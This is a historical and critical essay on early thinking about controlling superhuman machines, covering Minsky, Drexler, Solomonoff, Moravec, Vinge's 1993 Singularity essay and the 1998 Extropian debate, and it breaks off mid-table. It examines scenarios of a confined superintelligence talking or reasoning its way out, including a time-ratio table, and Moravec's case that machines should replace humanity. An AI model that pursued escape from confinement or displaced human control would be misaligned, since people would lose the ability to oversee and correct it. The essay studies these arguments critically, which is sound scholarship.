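Minsky said more in his afterword to the November 1984 reissue of Vernor Vinge's science fiction novella *True Names* (1981). A slightly different text of the afterword, *"Society of Mind" version of epilogue to Vernor Vinge's novel, "True Names"*, is dated 1 October 1984. In it he predicted the end of programming as people knew it. People would tell computers what they wanted in words, gestures or examples, and "intention-understanding programs" would write the code. Minsky looked forward to this but thought it carried serious risks.

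One risk Minsky saw was that people would no longer choose the means of carrying out their wishes. The more ways a servant has of carrying out a wish, the more ways there are for it to go wrong, and people may notice only when it is too late to turn back. Another risk was self-deception. Minsky thought that nobody has "pure and unmixed wishes", though people like to think that they know what they want and merely have trouble expressing it. He called goal-seeking programs that make themselves more and more powerful the "ultimate risk", because "the slightest accident of careless design" could lead them to place their own goals ahead of ours.

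In 1960 Wiener demanded that people be sure a machine has the purpose they really desire. If Minsky was right about self-deception, that is harder than it looks, because people may have no settled purpose to give the machine. Docility wouldn't help much, since a perfectly docile machine would carry out a muddled instruction.

Minsky also saw that people would be tempted to build the dangerous kind of machine because it would save them the effort of working out their own desires. He compared them to someone whose first wish to a genie is to be told what to wish for. Two years earlier, Good had described something similar as an option, writing that people might build an ultraintelligent machine first and then ask it about ethics.

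Minsky offered no remedy, and his examples all came from fiction, so they are illustrations more than evidence. His word "careless" implies that careful designers might succeed, but they would have to be very careful if the slightest accident can cause failure.

### Drexler on confinement

Drexler, an engineer, wrote *Engines of Creation* (1986) mainly about nanotechnology, by which he meant molecular machines that could build things atom by atom and in some cases copy themselves. He expected great benefits from them, including cheap goods, medicine that repairs individual cells, and settlements in space. He also expected AI systems to take over much of engineering and do it far faster than people. But he described thinking and self-copying machines as basic threats to human life, and spent a good part of the book on how to survive them.

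One of Drexler's proposals was confinement, in which people would limit a superhuman machine's contact with the world so that they could examine its results and use them safely. This was an alternative to Good's condition that the machine be docile. Drexler hoped to get useful work from a machine that nobody had to trust, provided that people could check what it produced.

Confinement seems most promising for engineering, because people can test a design before they rely on it. It is less promising when a flaw would show up only under rare conditions, or when the output is advice that people cannot test. Drexler also proposed running experiments with self-copying machines in sealed laboratories that information could leave but matter could not. That makes sense when the danger is that a machine might physically spread. But a superhuman mind might use the information it sends out to escape,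 and Vinge replied in 1993 that such a mind could talk its way out.

Drexler did not think a ban would work, because someone would develop the technology anyway. He concluded that responsible groups should develop it first and prepare defences. Moravec started from much the same premise about competition but reached a very different conclusion, so accepting the premise does not require giving up on control.

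### Solomonoff's estimate of speed

How much time people would have to check anything depends on how fast the machines improve. Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of the mathematical theory of inductive inference, put numbers on this. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, supposed that computing power per dollar doubles about every four years with the existing number of computer scientists, and that a larger research community speeds this up in proportion. Machines as capable as scientists would enlarge that community. His two equations are:

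dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

Here *c* is the size of the research community, human and artificial, with the human community counting as 1. *x* is the computing power that a dollar buys, *R* is the rate of spending on artificial researchers, and *A* is about 0.17, which gives the four-year doubling when *c* is 1. Together the equations yield:

dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

Because of the squared term, *c* grows faster than exponentially and becomes infinite after a finite time. Solomonoff guessed that in about forty years, ten thousand machines with the computing power of a human brain would cost $100 million. With spending of $10 million a year from then on, *c* would reach this "infinity point" about 11 years later. Cutting the budget does little to delay it in this model, since spending a tenth as much would only roughly double the wait, to 21.5 years.

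Solomonoff knew that an infinity in an equation usually means the equation no longer applies. He claimed only that hundredfold growth in the research community within those 11 years was very likely. Even this depends on twice as many researchers making progress twice as fast, which would not hold if discoveries became harder to find or factories took too long to build.

The social effect he worried about was "future shock". He listed the major advances of the previous century, from relativity and cars to lasers and computers, and asked readers to imagine meeting them all in a single year. He noted that people had used nuclear energy badly even though they had had decades to think about it. He proposed having the machines explain each new technology, and wrote that people would be "foolish indeed" to use one they could not understand. He thought the machines could also predict the results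 of social policies.

Solomonoff discussed five limits on prediction but not the possibility that a machine might have aims that conflict with ours. He mostly assumed that Good's condition would hold. He came closest to the question of control when he considered predictions that come true because someone publishes them. If many people get hurt under one such prediction and nobody does under another, the machine determines what happens by choosing between them. Solomonoff suggested giving it "ethical guidelines" or letting a human choose, but did not discuss the problem further.

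### Moravec's argument

Moravec had no such blind spot. He first set out his view in a magazine article, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (Moravec, 1978), and expanded it into *Mind Children* (1988). Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*, recalled that the article had imagined humanlike machines within ten years if someone paid for a crash programme. In *Mind Children* he expected them in forty years, and in 1998 he again expected them in forty years, on cheaper computers. His forecasts kept moving but his argument hardly changed. It runs:

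1. Intelligent machines threaten our existence, because they will have enormous advantages over us in any competition.
2. Competition makes them unavoidable, because a society that uses them will outgrow one that does not.
3. A culture that grows slowly will sooner or later meet a disaster that it cannot survive.
4. So people should go ahead and build the machines.

*AI Risk & Opportunity* quotes a passage from *Mind Children* in which Moravec asked why we should "rush headlong into an era of intelligent machines" and answered that we have very little choice "if our culture is to remain viable".

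### Do the machines threaten our existence?

Moravec gives his fullest reasons for the first step in the 1978 article. Machines only as clever as people would cost less to make and maintain, never tire, and work in places where keeping people alive is expensive, such as the deep ocean and outer space. They could also work as programmers and engineers, improving the machines that came after them. He wrote that "homo sapiens will simply be outclassed", however benevolent people made the machines.

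Good thought that whether the machine would be a benefit depended on its docility. Moravec's remark about benevolence removes most of the point of that condition, because he expected even kind machines to end up in control.

But machines could outclass people without people dying out. Moravec predicted that machines would multiply until the ratio of people to machines "approaches zero", which could happen even if the human population stayed at ten billion, as long as the number of machines kept growing. To conclude that people would go extinct, Moravec also needed to claim that the machines would take something people need to live, or that people would stop having children.

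Moravec described how this could happen in a 1995 interview with Charles Platt for *Wired*. Robot factories in space might do dangerous research for companies on Earth. If a company failed, its research division would carry on unsupervised as "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife", according to the excerpt in Elon University's collection of predictions. All the local materials would then become machines. The story is speculative, but it is a much better argument for danger than the one about ratios.

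### Is it unavoidable?

Moravec thought that societies, like organisms, face evolutionary pressure, and that the fastest-growing ones come to dominate. He wrote in 1978 that the human members of a space colony would increasingly be a "parasitic drag", so colonies with fewer humans would expand faster.

Moravec's argument is plausible where many societies compete and none can restrain the others. It is weaker if the leading countries can agree on limits and check that everyone keeps to them, and Moravec did not show that this is impossible. He suggested that we might meet invaders from the stars who had never slowed their own development. An agreement on Earth would not protect us from them, but he gave no reason to expect them soon.

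Moravec also wavered about whether people have a choice. In another excerpt at Elon University, he told Platt in 1995 that progress is "inflicted on people" as natural evolution is. Yet in a passage from *Mind Children*, quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Hans Moravec’s*, people choose their own goals and use their foresight to "guide the watchmaker's hand", the watchmaker being evolution. If people can guide evolution that far, they might also guide it towards machines they control. Even if the machines are certain to come, it doesn't follow that people should hurry, or that it makes no difference which machines they build.

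### Does a slow culture die?

Moravec wrote that the universe "is one random event after another". He expected a virus deadly to humans, an asteroid impact or an invasion from the stars sooner or later. In 1978 he also listed the sun going nova, and in 1988 he replaced this with the sun expanding and added a black hole that swallows the galaxy. Larger disasters happen less often, so a culture that grows fast enough "has a finite chance of surviving forever".

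The mathematics is sound. A culture with a constant 1% chance of destruction every century will almost certainly perish eventually. If it grows so capable that the risk halves every century, the risks add up to only about 2%, and it has roughly a 98% chance of lasting forever. But growth alone is not sufficient, because the risk has to fall fast enough to keep the total small.

The sun will take billions of years to expand, and an asteroid large enough to end civilization is very unlikely to hit in any given century, so spending an extra fifty years on making the machines safe would hardly affect the chance of surviving either. A deadly virus is more urgent, but people can prepare for one without superhuman machines. These dangers are therefore a reason to grow eventually, but they give little reason to rush.

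It also leaves the machines out of the list of dangers, though Moravec had just said that they threaten our existence. For people, that threat may well be larger than all the others he named. He could leave it out only because his aim was to save "our culture", which the machines would carry on.

### People and their culture

I think the argument fails here, at least as a reply to someone worried about human survival. The "our" in "our existence" refers to people, but "our culture" is a body of knowledge, skills and habits that something else might inherit. If every human died and machines kept our libraries and built on our science, the culture would have survived in Moravec's sense, but anyone who had feared human extinction would still have been right to fear it.

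Moravec anticipated this objection in 1978 and had several answers. His main one was that biology already ensures that each of us will die. We can hope to live on only through our children and our culture, he argued, so we should be happy to see that culture become as capable as possible. This may persuade people who care most about what they leave behind. But someone who accepts dying at eighty can still object to belonging to the last generation, or to dying at forty because machines needed the land.

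He also thought the machines would probably keep a record of human minds and genes, and could bring back "a whole human community" if the need arose. He wrote that the machine society can do this and "for its own benefit probably should". Whether it does would depend on what the machines want, so the argument brings back the question of control it was meant to make unnecessary.

Moravec's remaining answer was to let people become machines. He imagined a surgeon copying the brain into a computer about a hundred neurons at a time, while the patient stays awake and compares each simulated clump with the original. If this works and the patient really survives it, some people could keep up with the machines, an idea that Kurzweil later made central to his own optimism. This would be the best of the three answers, but Moravec offered it to "the egomaniacs among us", and he expected the uploaded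 minds to swap memories and skills until individuality gradually gave way to a "community mind". In *Matter Over Mind*, a review of *Mind Children* for The New York Review of Books, the physicist Roger Penrose (1990) called the operation "horrific", although he supposed that some readers might not find it so.

Even the survival of the culture is doubtful on Moravec's own account. In a *Mind Children* passage on organism.earth, he predicts a world of thinking machines as different from the living world as life is from the "lifeless chemistry that preceded it". We would not normally say that this chemistry survives in us in the way people hope their culture will survive. The machines would descend from our culture but might keep very little of it.

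### Machines as children

Moravec's argument therefore depends mostly on the successor view, summed up in the title *Mind Children*, that the machines are our offspring. Parents do not usually think it a tragedy that their children will outlive and outdo them, and Moravec thought we should feel the same way about our machines. He was serious in describing machines as our successors, which Butler had done half-seriously in 1863.

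The comparison is partly convincing. If the machines were conscious, led good lives and cared about some of what we care about, a future full of them would be very valuable. Good had given a world of machines without consciousness a value of zero, but Moravec at least expected machine consciousness to become comparable with ours.

But parents also influence how their children turn out, and most would be horrified if the children pushed them out of the house. The successor view needs its own conditions on what the machines are like and how they take over. Meeting these conditions would take work that looks much like giving a machine the right aim, and a hurried project could produce descendants nobody would be proud of.

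### Laws for robots, 1993

Moravec still discussed human control after *Mind Children*. In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec (1993) described how people could live comfortably for some time among machines far more intelligent than themselves. Fully automated companies would do all the work and pay taxes, and the public would live on the tax revenue, like pensioners from birth. People would keep the vote and deny it to robots. He had few qualms about this "disenfranchised bondage", because people could build robots to enjoy it.

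Designers would build the safeguards into the machines by writing all of corporate law, including human rights and antitrust rules, into each robot company's motives, so that it would not want to cheat. "Police" clauses would make law-abiding companies act together against a rogue one, and a company that grew too large would have to split up. A human who wanted to become a machine would have to give up legal standing and leave Earth, with a payment large enough to set up a home in space.

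This plan for control is more detailed than any that Good published, but it has weak points, several of which appear in Moravec's own account. He expected companies to find "creative interpretations" of their laws, which people would have to correct over a period of tuning. This is Minsky's worry about misinterpreted wishes, but Moravec did not say how much harm the companies might do before the tuning was finished. He also expected companies to understand their customers well enough to manipulate them "like adults redirecting toddlers", even though these same people's votes are supposed to keep the companies in check.

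Moravec's 1991 essay *The Universal Robot* presents a further conflict. In it, he predicted that robot slaves would make more and more of their own decisions and "slowly develop a volition" and purposes. Built-in laws might prevent this, but if they only delayed it, the robots' servitude would be temporary.

### *Robot*, 1998

By the time of his next book, *Robot: Mere Machine to Transcendent Mind*, Moravec plainly thought that human control of the machines would be temporary. In *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, he warned that robots "could displace us from existence" fairly quickly. He was "not as alarmed as many" because he considered the machines humanity's progeny and its best hope for a long-term future. He advised people to help the machines as much as they could, and to "bow out" once they had nothing more to offer.

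He still wanted humans to have a comfortable retirement first. He thought people could create "tame" superintelligences and induce them to protect and support humans "for a while", as some grown children look after elderly parents. He wrote that this would need advance planning and diligent maintenance, and gave a chapter to suggestions. But he thought the future belonged to the "wild" intelligences, which people could not constrain. In its 1999 notice of the book, The Futurist told readers to look forward to a long and idyllic retirement, and in the next paragraph that they might end up as pets or as animals in a nature preserve.

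Moravec kept Good's condition of human control for humanity's retirement but dropped it for everything after that. He thought that people could not control the machines forever and did not need to. He chose this position deliberately, having worked out in some detail how control might work and where it might fail. He also made the danger clear to his readers, telling them that the machines might replace them and asking them to welcome it.

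## Vernor Vinge's 1993 essay

Like Moravec, Vinge (1993) expected competition to bring superhuman machines whether or not anyone wanted them, but he did not ask people to welcome them. *The Coming Technological Singularity* argues that nobody can meet Good's condition.

### The word before the essay

In a 2001 interview, Vinge recalled that he first used the phrase "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. In a short piece for the magazine *Omni* in January 1983, he compared the creation of intelligences greater than our own to the centre of a black hole, and predicted that the world would "pass far beyond our understanding". The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry quotes the interview and part of the *Omni* piece. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, Vinge calls the *Omni* piece his first "fling at the Singularity" in print.

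Vinge's worry in that passage was about storytelling: he wrote that anyone who set a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible. He was describing a problem of prediction and did not mention control there. Prediction and control are easy to confuse, but people might fail to predict a machine that does exactly what they want, and they might predict quite well that a machine will harm them.

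Other writers soon used the word more loosely. A 1989 story quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction describes the Singularity as a time when technology changes too fast for people to keep up. Vinge insisted in 1993 that superhuman intelligence was the essence of the Singularity.

### A talk to space engineers

Vinge gave the essay as a talk at Vision-21, a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute held in Westlake, Ohio, on 30 and 31 March 1993. The symposium aimed to encourage thinking about space exploration over the next thousand years, according to the catalogue entry for NASA's *Vision 21* (1993). Chen's *Vision 21 Symposium* (1992) had announced Vinge as a mathematician and science fiction writer. Moravec was another keynote speaker.

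The essay appeared in the proceedings of NASA's *Vision-21* (1993), alongside papers on Mars rovers and rocket engines. The proceedings also include notes from a workshop where people could talk to Vinge. The notes cover computer tools for sculptors and public access to the Internet, but they don't mention control, which came up in Moravec's workshop and in a panel discussion.

Many more people probably read the essay in *Whole Earth Review* that winter, under the title *Technological Singularity*. Stewart Brand wrote in his introduction that the idea had "haunted" him since he read Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986). He had asked Vinge for something on the subject, and Vinge sent a revised version of the paper. This version lacks the original subtitle, "How to Survive in the Post-Human Era", and the abstract, which asked whether people could guide events so as to survive, but it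 keeps the arguments against control.

### Four routes and a window

Vinge listed four ways in which superhuman intelligence might arise:

- Computers become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- A large computer network "wakes up", together with its users, as a superhuman entity.
- The links between people and computers become so close that the users themselves count as superhuman.
- Biologists find ways to improve the human intellect.

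Good wrote his condition for a machine separate from the people who control it. That fits the first route well, but if the superhuman mind were partly a person, it is hard to say who would control whom.

Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He gave dates because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had spent thirty years promising success within thirty years. Vinge based his estimate mainly on the steady improvement of computer hardware, and he acknowledged its weakness. He reported that most participants at a 1992 workshop thought computers would match the raw power of a brain in ten to forty years, but that a minority suspected single neurons do far more computing than people assumed. If the minority was right, the machines of the day might be ten billion times too weak, and the Singularity might never happen.

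Vinge still considered the window reasonable in notes he wrote in 2003, which accompany a reprint of *Technological Singularity* in *The Transhumanist Reader* (2013). By then he thought the best argument against a Singularity was that people might build powerful enough hardware but never learn to write software that organises it into a superhuman mind.

Vinge expected the event to be sudden and probably to surprise even the researchers who caused it. He imagined one of them protesting that all the previous models had been "catatonic". This matters for Good's condition because people who plan to ask the first ultraintelligent machine how to control it must first notice that they have built one.

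### Nobody's tool

After quoting Good, Vinge remarks that the machine would no more be our tool than we are the tools of rabbits. This is a weak argument, because rabbits did not build us or choose what we want. The comparison shows that more intelligent creatures do not automatically serve less intelligent ones, but it leaves open whether people could build one that does.

Vinge's real reasons come later in the essay, where he discusses Drexler's proposal for confinement. In the NASA version he called this Good's machine "with a dose of caution", so he evidently meant his objections to apply to Good too. The magazine text of *Technological Singularity* omits that remark, so it presents Good's condition and, some way further on, the case against confinement without connecting the two.

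### Confinement against a faster mind

To show that confinement fails, Vinge asked readers to imagine being shut in their own house with only a limited data link to masters outside, who think a million times more slowly. He was sure that within a few years of their own time, the readers could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free.

The ratio is more extreme than it sounds:

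| Time outside | Time for the confined mind |
|---|---|
| 1 second | 11.6 days |
| 1 minute | 1.9 years |
| 1 hour | 114 years |
| 1 day | about 2,700 years |
| 3 weeks | about 57,000 years |

The "period of years" that Vinge allowed for planning an escape could pass in a few minutes of outside time. He guessed that such a mind would burn out in a few weeks of outside time, but by its own clock that would still be longer than recorded history.

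However, the mind would have this advantage only in thinking. It can learn about its guards only as fast as they respond. If they answer a hundred messages a day, it has about 27 years to compose each one but only a hundred chances a day to find out what works on them. The guards can answer fewer messages, and they can refuse to act on anything they cannot check.

The guards may also control when the mind runs. If it runs on their computer, they could let it run for one second, which gives it more than eleven days of thought, and then stop it for a month while they study the result. This would remove most of the danger that comes from speed, along with most of the benefit. A rival who never paused their own machine would get ahead, so the argument from speed also depends partly on competition.

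Vinge also pointed out that speed isn't enough without intelligence, asking whether a dog's mind, running very fast for a thousand years, would ever arrive at a human insight. He called a mind that is merely fast "weakly superhuman" and one that is better in kind "strongly superhuman". The prisoner in the house can escape because he is as clever as his masters. If matching their intelligence is enough, a strongly superhuman prisoner should escape more easily, though Vinge did not argue this separately.

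He also assumed that the prisoner wants to leave. A person would, but a machine might not, and confinement would then be a precaution in case its makers had got its aims wrong. Vinge's example shows that people should not rely on confinement alone to hold a hostile mind, though not that every superhuman mind would be hostile.

### Built-in rules

People could also try to build rules into the machine, like the Laws of Robotics in Isaac Asimov's stories. Vinge argued that rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine clearly less able than one without them, so human competition would favour the more dangerous machines without rules.

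Vinge's argument works only if safety rules reduce a machine's ability enough for rivals to exploit the difference. But a rule puts the owner at a disadvantage only when it forbids something the owner wants. A company loses nothing if its accounting software is built not to embezzle. The owner does lose something when the danger falls on other people, or when speed matters more than caution. For example, an army whose machines fire without waiting for approval may defeat one whose machines wait. The argument is therefore much stronger for weapons than for most products.

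Vinge found the Asimov dream "wonderful". He pictured a willing slave with a thousand times its owner's abilities, which could grant every safe wish and still have 99.9% of its time free. Serving people would therefore barely handicap the machine, so the loss of ability would have to come from what the rules prohibit. He gave no example of this. He also gave no separate reason why people could not build a machine that wants to serve them, which Good had proposed in 1958.

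Vinge's remarks during the panel discussion support a better objection to built-in rules. Geoffrey Landis, the moderator, asked how an intelligent being could design an algorithm more intelligent than itself. According to the transcript in the NASA proceedings, Vinge answered that people would use their existing tools to generate partial solutions and keep the ones that worked. He said the makers would not understand the final creature, just as parents do not fully understand their children. People who do not understand a mind are badly placed to write a rule into it or check that it follows the rule. That would be a problem even without rivals, but Vinge did not use it to argue against built-in rules in the essay.

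### Bans

Vinge thought bans would fail too. He wrote that progress would continue even if all the world's governments understood the threat and were "in deadly fear of it". He argued that every advance in automation brings such a large economic, military or even artistic advantage that forbidding such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

Like Moravec's argument from competition, this argument is weaker if governments can agree on limits, and in the case Vinge chose, they would all have reason to agree. The "someone else" would then have to be a private group or a government that cheats. Their chances would depend on how much the work costs and how easily inspectors could detect it, neither of which Vinge discussed.

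Vinge's claims about competition and control are also in tension. Getting the machine first is an advantage only if it does what its owner wants. If a superhuman machine would be nobody's tool, it would not be the winner's either, so a government that believed Vinge would have little reason to race. He could reply that no government faces this choice all at once, because each small improvement is useful and nobody knows which one will be the last that people can control. That reply is plausible, but it makes the Singularity inevitable only if people fail to see the danger in time, and Vinge had said that seeing it would make no difference.

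According to the NASA notes on Moravec's workshop at the symposium, the audience challenged his assumption that intelligent machines would keep a Darwinian drive to compete. On the panel, the virtual reality pioneer Myron Krueger asked what logic required machines to compete. Vinge replied that the first successful robots would probably be ones whose creators had a motive for making them competitive. His answer traces the problem to the people who build the machines rather than to the machines themselves, and people do sometimes manage to restrain competition among themselves.

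Carol Stoker, a planetary scientist at NASA, asked the panel whether building machines that would put people out of business was "where we want to be". Krueger answered that the work had momentum, and that there was a competition to reach the place she did not want to go. Nobody suggested how to stop the work, and the panellists then discussed leisure among hunter-gatherers.

### Amplifying human intelligence

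Vinge argued that people can neither prevent the Singularity nor confine it, but he added that "we are the initiators". He wrote that small things can trigger an avalanche, and that people are free to set initial conditions that make the outcome less hostile to them, though the right nudge may not be clear. This view is closer to Good's than the remark about rabbits suggests, because Good's condition is also about how the first machine starts out. But Good hoped that people would stay in control afterwards, whereas Vinge expected them to influence only the beginning.

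His suggested nudge was intelligence amplification, or IA, which means using computers to make people more intelligent instead of building a separate mind. He thought it would probably be much easier than AI. Evolution has already solved the hardest problems in human brains, and building on them should be simpler than first working out what we are and then making a machine that is all of that. Some of his proposals were modest:

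- chess tournaments that admit teams of a human and a computer
- programs that help artists, or that let the user guide the program as well as the other way round
- software that helps a group of people work better than its members would alone
- the Internet, which he thought was progressing fastest and might lead to a Singularity before anything else did

Others would connect computers directly to the nervous system. A link carrying only 100 bits per second could help stroke victims who otherwise had to choose from menus. A connection to the optic nerve might carry a million bits per second, but it would need a huge web of precisely placed electrodes. Vinge therefore suggested experiments on animal embryos, whose brains could grow around the hardware.

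Intelligence amplification (IA) could appeal to anyone worried about control because people would be part of the superhuman mind and would not have to rely on the docility of a separate one. Vinge had hoped that IA would be clearly safer. He concluded that it might give people more options, but he found some of his own suggestions "a little scarey".

One of Vinge's reviewers had pointed out that amplifying individuals would create a "rather sinister elite". Vinge also thought that evolution had left humans treating competition as deadly, and that a mind built from scratch might be kinder than one that grew out of "fang and talon". Intelligence amplification (IA) would therefore keep human vices as well as human values in the superhuman mind, and everyone who wasn't amplified would depend on the goodwill of those who were. Vinge still wanted AI research to keep its funding, and he expected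 the two fields to help each other.

Vinge remained interested in this route. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, he described humanity as already a "greater-than-human source of wisdom" that technology could enlist step by step. Gradual change also suited his other hopes. His 2003 notes to *Technological Singularity* distinguish a "soft takeoff", which takes decades or more, from a "hard takeoff", which takes a few hundred hours. He thought people could plan for a soft takeoff but would find it very difficult to plan for a hard one. The worst case he could imagine was an arms race between two countries, in which people surrendered all control to destructive goals in the last few hours.

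### Extinction, and what might be worse

Vinge wrote that the era after the Singularity could be "pretty bad". The physical extinction of the human race was one possibility, but he added that it might not be the scariest, and invited readers to think about the different ways people treat animals. Superhuman minds might still have uses for minds of human ability, for example as components that only process signals. Some of these minds might be quite humanlike, yet so single-mindedly devoted to their work that people in 1993 would have put them in a mental hospital.

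Vinge hoped for something better from a "Meta-Golden Rule", which he remembered Good proposing in the 1960s, though he couldn't find the source. In Vinge's paraphrase, the rule is to treat our inferiors as we would like our superiors to treat us. He thought that if people could follow it, this might say something about how plausible such kindness is in the universe. But he admitted that it was hard to explain how the stronger party would benefit, and said that most of his friends did not believe in the rule. If Vinge remembered correctly, Good's rule relies on the machine being kind once it is no longer docile, which is a quite different hope from his 1965 condition that the machine be docile.

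### Inevitable and unknowable

The essay that popularized the term "Singularity" was thus not optimistic about control. Vinge mentioned his own optimism but admitted that he would sometimes feel more comfortable viewing these events from a thousand years away. Still, two of his claims could lead readers to stop asking about control.

Vinge argues that if the Singularity can happen, it will. People might still affect what kind of mind arrives, which is why he wrote about initial conditions, but a reader who accepts his claim may wrongly conclude that effort is useless. He argues for inevitability confidently and memorably, but he is hesitant when he advises people what to do.

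The other claim is that nobody can know what comes afterwards. In *Singular Visionary* (Kelly, 1995), an interview for the technology magazine *Wired*, Vinge told Kevin Kelly that things would be "completely unknowable beyond that point". He also said that technology was close enough to being out of control that human intervention had become a "weaker and weaker constraint". If nothing about the machines is knowable, there seems little point in asking what they will want or whether anyone could influence that.

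That conclusion also goes too far. A weak chess player cannot predict a strong program's moves but can be fairly sure that it will try to win, since its makers built it to do that. People might likewise know something about a machine's aims without being able to foresee its actions. Complete ignorance would also undermine Vinge's own pessimism, because he could not then be confident that control would fail. He did not really believe in complete ignorance, since he described the minds of the post-human era in detail. Towards the end of the essay he made a different claim, that the new era would be "too different to fit into the classical frame of good and evil". Readers who accepted this might find it hard to say what control was supposed to protect.

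Early reactions differed. In 1994 a contributor to *Science Fiction Eye*, quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, mocked people who talked excitedly about the Singularity and dismissed microelectronics and genetic engineering as doomed industries. Ken MacLeod's novel *The Stone Canal* (1996) includes a promise that people will one day control the Singularity as they learned to control fire. Vinge had a chance to answer critics in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson, 1998), which Hanson organised and then opened to the Extropians' mailing list.

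## The Extropians and the 1998 debate on Vinge

The Extropians were a natural audience for Vinge, because they hoped to use technology to become more than human. Max More, a philosopher from Bristol, led the movement and ran the Extropy Institute in California. In *The Principles of Extropy*, Cordeiro dates the movement's magazine to 1988, the Institute to 1990, its email list to 1991 and its first conferences to 1992. The Observer (1995) described a loose group that included programmers, scientists, philosophy graduates and libertarians.

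Many people who later became well known for writing about superintelligence were on the list. In *a double feature on the extropians* (2023), Maxwell Tabarrok names Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Hanson, Drexler and Minsky among the prominent Extropians. The Extropians discussed the danger, at least among themselves. Tabarrok was surprised by how much of the present debate about AI and existential risk he found in posts from 1996.

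It is unclear whether anyone kept a full record of the list's private years. Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* implies that somebody has a copy, but More (1996), in *Re: is there an archive for the extropians?*, said there was no archive for the first five years. He suggested that people could add their own best posts, though he thought this might be too much trouble. Freeman had once asked why the list was private, and someone who knew refused to tell him. The public archive began in July 1996, so it covers the 1998 debate on Vinge.

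### The Extropian Principles

More set out the movement's values in a document that he revised every few years. According to the Extropy Institute's *Support our future*, the document was meant to help people make sense of new "opportunities, challenges, and dangers" without committing them to particular beliefs, technologies or policies. That aim may partly explain why it contains so little about AI.

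In version 2.6 of *The Extropian Principles*, More (1996) mentioned artificial intelligence only in a list of technologies that would speed up change. He favoured "careful and cautious development of powerful technologies", but added in the same sentence that Extropians would not "stifle evolutionary advancement". He did not say what caution would involve, or what to do if it required a delay.

Elsewhere in the document, More treated risk as a personal matter. Extropians wanted to judge the risks of experimenting on themselves, and they objected to governments doing it for them. This is reasonable for someone who tries an untested drug, but not for someone who builds a machine that could harm everyone, because most of the people at risk would have had no say. More also wrote that Extropians should respect other people's right to direct their own lives. That principle seems to count against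 imposing such a risk on them, but he did not apply it to AI.

Max More expected people to eventually merge with their technology in a "posthuman synthesis". If that happened, there would be no separate machine to control. But he thought the merger would come at the end of a long process, and a dangerous machine could arrive first.

More posted a draft of version 3.0 of the Extropian Principles on 4 September 1998, two days before the open debate on Vinge began (More 1998, *Extropian Principles 3.0*). Version 2.6 had mentioned that some Extropians expected a Singularity, "a time in the future" beyond which nobody could accurately foresee life. More left this out of the finished version of 3.0 (More 1998, *The Extropian Principles*). He also added some caution, writing that Extropians steer between complacency and recklessness and that people should design technologies "that suit us". However,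 his warning about unintended consequences was about reforming society.

The first ten books Max More recommended included Drexler's *Engines of Creation* and Moravec's *Mind Children*, both of which discuss how machines could end the human race.

### Hanson's invitation

Robin Hanson, an economist then at Berkeley, thought conversations about the Singularity ranged too widely to test any one idea. So he asked 34 people, including himself, to comment on Vinge's version, and 13 did. His published list of invitees includes Good, Minsky, Drexler and Moravec, none of whom commented. Good's comment would have been especially interesting, because he wrote his note about extinction the same year.

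Vinge replied to each comment, and an open discussion followed on the Extropians' list. In *Vinge Discussion will be 9/6-19*, Hanson (1998) arranged for Vinge and the commenters to receive every message with "singularity" in its subject line.

Vinge reduced his position to two claims, neither of them about control. The first was that people could plausibly create superhuman intelligence if technical progress continued for another few years. The second was that progress would then become "qualitatively less understandable" than in the past. The debate hardly touched on his 1993 arguments against confinement, built-in rules and bans, which made up most of his case that nobody could meet Good's condition.

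### Speed and unknowability

In his own comment, Hanson questioned whether more intelligent machines would improve themselves faster and faster. He argued that the easiest improvements come first, so further improvements can get harder even as the engineer gets better. Computers had made engineers much more productive for decades without speeding up Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip. A one-time gain in intelligence might therefore raise output once without raising the rate of growth.

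On the list, Hanson applied this to an argument by Yudkowsky. Suppose computers as capable as people do the research and take two years to double their own speed. The next doubling takes two years of their time but only one year of ours, the one after that takes six months of ours, and so on. The total is 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, or four years, after which computing power is infinite. Hanson replied that hardware had not improved faster in proportion to the number of people working on it, and that doubling the number of researchers next year would probably not halve the doubling time. Solomonoff's 1985 model has the same weak point. Yudkowsky answered that he had only meant to illustrate positive feedback, and that he expected nanotechnology and better thinking to matter more than speed.

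More expected slower change for a different reason. He argued that needing money, experiments and the cooperation of people and companies would hold a superintelligence back. He predicted "a Surge, not a Singularity".

The other main dispute was whether people could understand superhuman minds. Vinge had compared people to goldfish. Hanson objected that goldfish fail to understand us because they cannot think abstractly at all, whereas people can, and already have sciences of the mind. Michael Nielsen, a quantum theorist, pointed out that the laws of physics would limit even the most powerful AI, so people could at least rule some futures out. Hal Finney, a list member, noted that even insects predict people well enough for their own purposes, since a butterfly that flees large animals often escapes the collector.

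Both disputes matter for control, though most participants did not say so. If Hanson and More were right about speed, people would have time to notice and correct mistakes. Prediction also helps, but it is not enough, since Finney's butterfly can sometimes predict what the collector will do but cannot influence what the collector wants.

### The thirteen comments on control

The table sorts the comments by the five treatments of Good's condition. Some of the classifications are debatable, because several commenters wrote only a sentence or two on the subject.

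| Commenter | Main subject | On the machines' aims or control | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gregory Benford | Why most people will not take part | Superhuman minds will still depend on the rest of humanity for physical power | Leaves it out |
| David Brin | The history of hopes for transcendence | Asks whether we can design successors that think of themselves as human | Keeps it, as a question |
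| Damien Broderick | Meanings of the Singularity, and longer lives | Without early analysis, people may lose the chance to steer | Keeps it, in passing |
| Nick Bostrom | Whether the future is predictable | A superintelligence will have its creators' values unless they make a serious mistake | Assumes it will be met, with some argument |
| Alexander Chislenko | How to measure progress | Wants many independent agents, with safeguards and ways to balance their goals | Keeps it as work to be done |
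| Robin Hanson | Speed and understanding | Nothing | Leaves it out |
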